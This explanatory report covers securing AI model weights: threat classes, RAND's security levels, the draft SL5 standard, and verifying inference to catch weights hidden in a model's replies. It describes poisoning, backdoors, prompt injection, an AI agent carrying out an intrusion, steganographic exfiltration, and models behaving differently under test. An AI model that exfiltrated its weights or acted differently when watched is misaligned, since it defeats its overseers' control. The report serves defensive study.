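# Protecting AI models from theft and tampering, and whether security keeps pace with AI in critical operations

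## What has to be protected, and from whom

AI model security means protecting a trained model, the data behind it and the computers that run it against people who want to copy, alter or disable them. The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between them. Together the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them can run it. Some writers use "AI security" more broadly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes AI tools for defenders and ways of containing AI agents that may be malicious, though it also lists the weights among the critical assets.

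### From training data to a working application

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model that a water utility later uses to run pumps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries, describes the stages such a model goes through. The company begins by collecting and cleaning text and other material, much of it from the internet. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), notes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. Theft therefore matters less at this stage than later, because a thief could get a good part of the data elsewhere. The exception is private data, such as records that the utility supplies to adapt the model to its own pipes and pumps. Tampering is the bigger danger at this stage. Someone who plants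 material in the training data (data poisoning) can change how the finished model behaves, and may be able to build in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

The first and most expensive part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Software feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. During this process, engineers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. A stolen checkpoint may be less capable than the final model, but it can hold most of what the first part of training produced. It may also comply with harmful requests, because developers usually train the model to refuse them later in training. Altering a checkpoint damages the model that is later built from it, because all later training starts from that checkpoint.

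RAND focused on the weights partly because they condense everything that went into the model, including computing that cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs very little else to use the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture (the layout of the network) from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power to run the model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND also thought the weights were easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because they fill terabytes of storage, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture.

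Know-how may still be worth more than weights to some thieves. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though that person can keep using it on later generations of models. A thief can also retrain stolen weights to remove their safeguards. An intruder who overwrites the weight file, rather than just copying it, could change the model for every customer at once.

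The utility has no direct access to the weights. It sends requests to an inference server, a computer that holds the weights and produces the model's answers. Customers expect that server to be online at all times, which limits how far the developer can isolate it. Someone who breaks into it might get the weights, the customers' questions, or passwords and keys that open other systems. An attacker could also change the weights, or leave the model alone and change the software around it, such as the filter that blocks harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from this larger system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

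The utility's own application is the last link in the chain. It passes sensor readings to the model and turns the model's answers into pump settings, so a wrong answer can empty a reservoir. An attacker who steals the application's login can do whatever the application can do. An attacker who can alter what the model reads doesn't need the weights. False sensor readings may be enough, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that a language model reads and then follows.

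### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort these harms by which of three properties an attacker destroys. The US Congress defined all three in federal law (govinfo, *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*), and NIST, the US standards agency, uses the same definitions across its publications. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". For the utility's model, the three properties are that outsiders cannot copy it, that it is still the model the developer meant to supply, and that it answers when the operators need it.

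Protecting a model's confidentiality, integrity or availability does little for the other two. If a thief copies the weights, the original still sits on its server and works as before, so tests of its behaviour won't reveal the theft and the owner may never notice. Encryption can stop a thief from reading the file, but it can't undo the damage if someone poisoned the training data a year earlier. A digital signature can't either, since it shows only that the file hasn't changed since somebody signed it. Availability can fail while the other two hold, as when an attacker floods the server with requests and a utility that relies on the model gets no answers. Protecting availability can also weaken confidentiality. Spare copies of the weights keep a service running when one machine fails, but RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes that a thief can take.

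A loss of secrecy at a supplier can also lead to a loss of integrity at its customer. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. By Cursor's account, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a key that the coding company had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from its coding agents. The records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.

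### Copying through answers, and misuse

A rival can imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, and many use the method legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. An outsider can try the same thing by asking a commercial model a great many questions and training on the replies. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model's abilities, but the defences against it have little in common with those against a break-in, because securing the weights does not protect the replies that customers receive. Distillation also produces only an imitation of the model, not the exact copy that a thief would get by taking the weights.

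Misuse, unlike tampering, doesn't change what a model does. The model works as its developer intended, but for someone who shouldn't be using it or for a purpose the developer forbids. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a form of misuse that investigators at Google call "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal a company's access to a language model and resell it, leaving the company with the bill. In some incidents the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Checking the model's weights would not reveal this kind of misuse. The remedies are spending limits, better-guarded credentials and monitoring for unusual use.

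### When the weights are public

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is irreversible, because a hosting site can take a file down but can't delete the copies people have already made. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The weights are no longer secret, and a user who keeps a copy still has the model during someone else's outage, so only the integrity of the weights still needs protecting. A user needs to know that the downloaded file is the one the developer released, and that nobody poisoned the model before its release. Flaws are also harder to fix, because the developer can't make users install a corrected version.

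An intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a large host of public models, shows the difference. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire attack and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company reported separately that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. The second finding mattered more to the people who download those models, because an altered model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

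Even when a model's weights are public, the data it processes can be confidential. The software company Notion used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside its product. It also used Fireworks to sort customer data for a feature that shows clients how they use AI. Notion reported that the data exposed by the breach included transcripts of customers' AI chats. Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese trade report on the company's bulletin. Both statements can be true if the transcripts came from the sorting work.

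### The attackers

The least capable attackers are hobbyists and lone hackers who try one trick on many targets. They can get surprisingly far because their success depends largely on defenders' mistakes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about stealing AI know-how thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, or trick an employee into helping.

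Criminal groups are better organised and want money. Fireworks linked the first of its two October breaches, which began with misused internal credentials, to a financially motivated gang. In the second, intruders came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. The first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, the company said, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 specifies that this included unfinished model weights. Bengio and colleagues had reported no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That statement now needs a qualification, although no account of the breach suggests that the intruders got a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

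Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to gain. A disgruntled engineer may know exactly where the checkpoints are, even without a gang's tools. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed about many kinds of attack but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. People with whom a developer has shared a model can also leak it. As of 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

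States have the most people and patience. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the fact that no state theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND sorts all these attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and sets a level of protection against each.

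### Security frameworks

A security framework sets out what an organisation should protect and how. Its main use is to let outsiders judge protection they can't inspect themselves. RAND supports a shared framework, arguing that a leak could harm people far beyond the company, so one security team's private view of the threat is a poor basis for deciding how much protection is enough.

Frameworks differ in how specific they are and whether they are mandatory. Voluntary guidance, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, helps an organisation manage its risks but leaves most of the choices to the organisation. AI companies also write their own policies, which call for stronger safety measures as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a more detailed catalogue of specific protective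 measures, or security controls, from which an organisation picks those that suit its systems. One control might require two people to approve a sensitive action. An overlay adds to or changes a catalogue for a particular use. An overlay for AI might apply the two-person rule to copying a checkpoint.

A law creates duties and can also define what counts as a failure. Under Title 44, an incident includes any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, so an intruder who is about to reach the data has already caused one. The controls in a voluntary catalogue become mandatory for a company if a regulator or a customer's contract requires them.

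### Keeping pace, and acting alone

Whether security can keep pace with AI is an open question. Gekker and colleagues think the gap between adoption and readiness is widening. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, while 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. The comparison is only suggestive, because an organisation can expect AI to affect cybersecurity without deploying AI tools itself. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The time that some defences take is a firmer reason for concern. Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, and they estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.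 A developer that starts such work today may finish it several generations of models later.

The other question is when security is good enough for an AI system to act alone. As long as the utility's model only gives advice, an operator can catch a bad answer before it affects the pumps. To remove the operator, the utility would need evidence that the model makes sound decisions and that the model now running is the one that passed the tests. Security can provide evidence only that the model is unchanged, and an unchanged model can still be wrong. Evidence of sound decisions is getting harder to obtain. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a trial may not carry over to the plant.

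## RAND's security levels and the draft standard for the highest one

The protection a model needs depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND (2024) therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. It first sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

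| Level | Attacks it would probably stop | Resources behind one such attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources |
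| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gap between criminals and states is wider than the difference in their budgets, because attackers in the top two classes can also use state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Those in OC5 also have expertise years ahead of anything public. OC3 is the most mixed class, containing both insiders and criminal syndicates. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the necessary measures only partly overlap.

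The definition of SL5 is also worded more cautiously than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacker its level describes, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most priority operations by the top states.

### How RAND matched defences to attackers

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to a model's weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The researchers included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts said they knew of secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought a new technique was likely to work. Some routes are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

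Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

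Each score describes a single operation, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, though they have many targets besides AI companies.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. The experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and they largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. The scale is therefore most reliable at its lowest levels, where the attacks are common and well documented.

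### What each level requires

For each level, RAND described a benchmark system with the minimum measures that the level would probably require. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it. SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and regular software updates, and a company gets much of this by using a modern cloud provider.

At SL2 the developer keeps the weights only on servers and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated management system. Outside reviewers test the defences, and the developer pays people who report flaws. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

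The SL3 benchmark assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. Authorised staff can use the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also hires an elite outside team to act as a malicious employee and sets traps to expose intruders. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, in case one fails.

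At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. Specialised chips protect the weights while the model is running, a technique called confidential computing. The company vets its investors as well as its staff, and the number of independent layers of security rises to four.

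SL5 has eight layers. Except when the model is in production use, its weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may enter the area unsupervised. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components work as specified. The model takes a constant time to answer, so that an observer can't learn anything from delays. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

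RAND presents these benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance regime. Extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

### Where ordinary standards fall short

A developer that wanted to move up the scale would normally begin with an established security standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, compared the most widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training.

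One difficulty is monitoring traffic inside the building. Conventional security concentrates on the perimeter, where equipment inspects what enters and leaves. In a training cluster, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which creates too much traffic for the usual monitoring tools. The connections between chips also have no points where an operator could install those tools. An intruder who gets past the perimeter may therefore be hard to spot.

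The management network is another weak point. Administrators use it to install firmware, restart machines and assign work, partly through small controllers built into each server. An attacker who takes over this network may be able to move from one machine to the rest of the cluster. FAI recommends isolating it and making its protection the highest priority.

FAI also found that existing standards don't adequately cover who may read checkpoints or how to verify that nobody has altered them. A checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but an IT department may see it as a routine backup because engineers normally use it to resume a training run after a failure. FAI wants operators to treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system.

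Responding to a detected attack is harder for an AI developer than for an ordinary office. Halting a large training run wastes expensive computing time, so managers have a reason to delay. The industry also lacks common terms for incidents such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, which makes it harder to prepare for them.

FAI proposes keeping the proven standards and writing an overlay for AI. The study covers only data centres where one company trains its own models. It leaves out sites that serve customers, where a developer must accept outside requests.

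### The draft standard for SL5

A month later, in March 2026, the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard, an overlay for the highest level. The task force is a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists Lisa Thiergart and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, as team members. Contributors to the standard included the head of security at OpenAI and his deputy-level counterpart at Anthropic, though according to the acknowledgements, being listed does not imply endorsement. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of choosing it.

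The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more of its money from its models' internal work and less from selling access to them, so it would lose less revenue by cutting them off from the internet. The company decides which models are capable enough to need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models".

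The online version of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families. Each control reproduces one from NIST SP 800-53 or its companion guide on supply chains and adds instructions for SL5. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation lets each organisation choose which actions need two people's approval. The added instructions emphasise operations on covered models and on the keys that protect them.

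The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would require. Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a programme for vetting staff. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which the group plans to add in later versions.

### An isolated network with a slow exit

The design has an outer zone, called the SL5 Network, and one or more inner zones, called weight enclaves. The SL5 Network has no connection to any external network. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The weight enclaves contain the covered models and every machine that needs direct access to the weights, whether for training, producing answers or studying how a model works internally. Each enclave must fit within one facility.

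A researcher at such a company can write and try out code for a new training method in the outer network, but nobody may program interactively inside an enclave. The code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it can run there. If a covered model designs its own experiments, they run in confined environments in the outer network, away from the weights.

Results leave the enclave through a connection whose maximum speed is fixed in hardware. Frontier weights fill terabytes, while the results researchers need are usually much smaller, so a low enough limit lets the results out but makes stealing the weights impractically slow. At one megabyte per second, for instance, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. The draft doesn't specify a limit because the right one depends on the model's size and the threat.

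Unlike monitoring, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. It depends on the weights being much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues say a developer would need other controls if that stopped being true. Some of RAND's experts had considered output limits extremely useful and barely disruptive to ordinary work, while others had thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Output is easier to limit on an internal research system than on a public chatbot, because the developer can reduce what the system sends out, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

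The physical rules draw on the US government's standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. All equipment on the SL5 Network must sit in "Red Zones", which normally have no windows and never contain wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy can analyse from a distance, so the machines that process covered models need shielded racks that reduce these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

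Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid relying on a single supplier. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. They can do less about the chips, which would have to protect the weights even from the computers that host them. Commercial chips only partly do this, and buyers have to request new security features years before manufacture.

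### Vetting and two-person rules

Every job in the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of the weights. All staff fill out a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. At the top two levels, it also interviews employees and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in more sensitive jobs must report foreign contacts and give notice of travel, and weight custodians accept restrictions on where they can work afterwards.

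Only staff at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a weight custodian. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone. The rule limits the damage if vetting misses a spy or someone later blackmails an employee. It wouldn't stop two people working together, so NIST suggests rotating the pairs.

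### Three open questions

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents. If it can't, developers may need classified government contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) said that the US government's clearance process is too slow for AI companies and that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens. A stricter system might exclude people the companies can't replace.

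It is also uncertain whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in outside data. An isolated network stops outsiders from connecting, but a model still needs training data, some of which may contain poisoned examples or hidden instructions. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available tools are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

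It is still unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which means moving huge amounts of data between them. The draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves, so any transfer above the speed limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. One speculative workaround is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying storage devices between them. Without a better method, a company that adopted SL5 might have to train each covered model at a single site.

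Under the draft standard, the company's own security chief would accredit its facilities. In the appendix, Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure how much assurance this provides compared with government accreditation. For customers and regulators, who accredits a site could matter as much as any of the technical measures, because they cannot inspect a sealed site themselves.

### Can any site withstand a state?

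Some of the experts RAND consulted thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation, while others thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The pessimists can cite many severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. Gekker and colleagues rank the protection of weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states.

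Supporters of SL5 reply that imperfect protection is still worth having. Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers can make attacks much more expensive even if the protection arrives late. The main technical reason to expect this is the use of independent layers. If each of eight layers had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, an attacker would get through all of them about once in 256 attempts. In practice the failures are often related, because one administrator may have access to several layers or the same faulty chip may be part of more than one.

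Neither side can settle the matter with a test, because nobody has built a complete SL5 site to attack. According to a staff profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building prototypes of such data centres with frontier developers. Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and the credentials of real insiders. Until someone runs tests like these, there is good reason to think that SL5 would make an attack harder, but much less reason to think that it would keep out a state prepared to spend years trying.

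### The cost to research

The other common objection is that researchers couldn't do their jobs under these rules. RAND found that the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart accepted part of the criticism, saying that dividing up information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models for users at all under SL5.

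The 2026 draft addresses some of these concerns. Staff can work from offices in cities, and they can run experimental code in the outer network without a full human review. The strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves. Some research would still suffer. People who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so they could no longer write a few lines of code, look at the result and try again. The company also could not serve the public from an SL5 Network, so the water utility from the earlier example would have to use a different, less closely guarded model.

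Nevo and the SL5 Task Force argue that preparing for SL5 doesn't have to slow developers down today. They could have the facilities and tools ready and apply the full restrictions only if their models became important enough. This is a good answer to the worry about research, but someone still has to pay for the preparation, because a company can switch to SL5 in six months only if it already has the buildings, chips and vetted staff. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. Nevo thinks companies are unlikely to pay for such protection themselves because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less on security.

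### Where developers stand

Outsiders have little reliable evidence about any particular developer's security. RAND warns that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and sometimes controversial, even for experts. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The estimate was informal, came from someone campaigning for stronger security, and is now a year and a half old.

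Public commitments vary just as widely. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments for models that raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Those criticisms concern version 2 of each company's safety framework, from 2025, so they don't establish what either company promises or does today.

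The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard identifies requirements that the AI chips then on the market did not meet, so no developer could have fully met the standard with commercial hardware.

No thefts had been confirmed up to December 2025, but this offers limited reassurance. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go on for years before anyone finds them.

### Know-how that no vault can hold

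In one case from Thiergart's talk, a Google engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design but no model weights. A RAND study published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026 examines this kind of know-how, concentrating on "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights helped halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

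A developer can keep weights in a few places, but an insight may exist at once in code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it. Its value has little to do with its size. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. A limit on outgoing data is very useful for protecting terabytes of weights, but it does almost nothing to protect an idea that fits in a few sentences.

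Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors. Most come from the 2024 study, but six are new, including reading someone's screen over their shoulder and the risk from former employees. The 20 experts who contributed were most worried about people, including staff who reveal too much in conversation or at a conference. AI tools can also leak secrets inside a company. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might show one team's method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

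The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Their central principle is to divide knowledge so that no one person can give away all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 formalises this with lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment. At ISL4, the company separates the compartments with encryption and may plant false information to trace leaks. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and some staff might live on site.

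These restrictions would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the cost. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

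A company can choose different levels for different secrets. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more interested in the weights. It also has to consider how long each secret will stay valuable. Some insights give a company an advantage for years, but others do so for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers them independently.

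## Detecting weights smuggled out in a model's answers

A cap on outgoing data is less useful on an inference server, which has to answer customers all day. An intruder who took over the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, a technique called steganography, and an accomplice with a normal customer account could collect them. A provider can't eliminate this channel without shutting down the service, so researchers have concentrated on making the leak slow and noticeable.

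### How long a leak would take

The time needed to steal a model this way is its size divided by the amount of hidden data that can leave each day:

T = M / (D × f)

Here M is the size of the model, D is the service's outgoing traffic per day, and f is the share of that traffic the intruder can use for hidden data.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. An intruder who could use all of that traffic would steal the model in one day. If defenders cut the usable share to 0.5%, only 5 gigabytes of hidden data could leave each day, and the theft would take 200 days. The paper writes the traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but its answer of about one day works only with gigabytes. At 1,000 gigabits (125 gigabytes)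 a day, even the faster theft would take eight days.

The figures for model size and daily text output are both rough. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A reader of that post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for the model, and the same range for the daily text from each data centre. The time needed for the theft depends only on the ratio between the two figures, so it would still be one day if both were ten times larger. One day is a worst case, because it assumes that the intruder controls every reply and that accomplices receive them all.

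A slow theft gives defenders more chances to notice it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a one-day theft would succeed 99% of the time and a 200-day theft only 13%. But they also found that thieves could shrink weights at least 16-fold before sending them, which would cut a 200-day theft to less than two weeks and raise its chance of success to 88%.

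Defenders can use compression too. A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' traffic, but compressing replies allows a lower cap, and text compresses better than weights do. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) and proposed compressing replies before they leave the server. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). They used a small language model to predict each reply, so that predictable words took fewer bits, and adapted it to topics such as medicine or mathematics. This shrank real chatbot replies to about 9% of their original size, compared with 18% without the adaptation. A provider could then lower its cap about elevenfold, so a theft that would have taken one day would take 11.

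They also tried a much more extreme method. A small model answers a question itself, then improves its answer by asking a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the protected server. Depending on the test, the small model corrected between 7% and 72% of the answers that it had got wrong and the stronger model had got right. That is a remarkable improvement from ten bits, but the method is far too unreliable for a commercial service.

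### Replaying a reply on a trusted machine

The other way to slow a leak is to reduce f, the share of traffic that can carry hidden data. Defenders can do this because they know what the model should have written. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the one with the largest (score ÷ temperature + random number)

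The temperature setting controls how varied the replies are. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. Anyone who has the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen at each point. An attacker who hides data in the replies has to change some of those choices.

In the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a secure log records every prompt, reply and seed, along with the model and software versions. A separate verification server picks replies from the log at random. It feeds each prompt and its complete reply into its own copy of the model, which scores every position in one pass. The server then applies the original seed and compares the token it would have chosen at each position with the one the customer received. It checks the reply this way instead of generating it again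 because a single different word would change everything after it.

Rerunning a model on the same prompt doesn't always reproduce the original answer, even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of tokens still matched, and that where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible candidates.

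The verifier therefore measures how far the delivered token fell short of the expected one. A small gap is probably harmless, but a wide one is hard to explain by rounding. To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues first collect replies from trusted hardware and measure the gaps that occur in honest use.

A mathematical proof that the server ran the right computation would be stronger evidence than replay, but it takes much more compute. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to produce such a proof for one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. Replay takes less compute than even generating the reply did, because it scores the finished reply in one pass, which typically achieves three to five times the throughput of generating it token by token.

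The verifier also needs to check only a sample. If a fraction p of replies carry hidden data, the chance that a random sample of n replies contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of including at least 100, the verifier needs a sample of 12,460. These sample sizes are the same whether the service sends a million replies a day or a billion. The verifier still has to recognise which replies in the sample carry hidden data.

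### The most that could stay hidden

Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data that any intruder could hide without choosing a token the verifier would reject. They didn't stage a theft. The intruder can't hide anything at a position where the verifier would accept only one token, but where it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. If two tokens were acceptable at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else, the intruder could hide an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits if the intruder could choose freely from the whole vocabulary.

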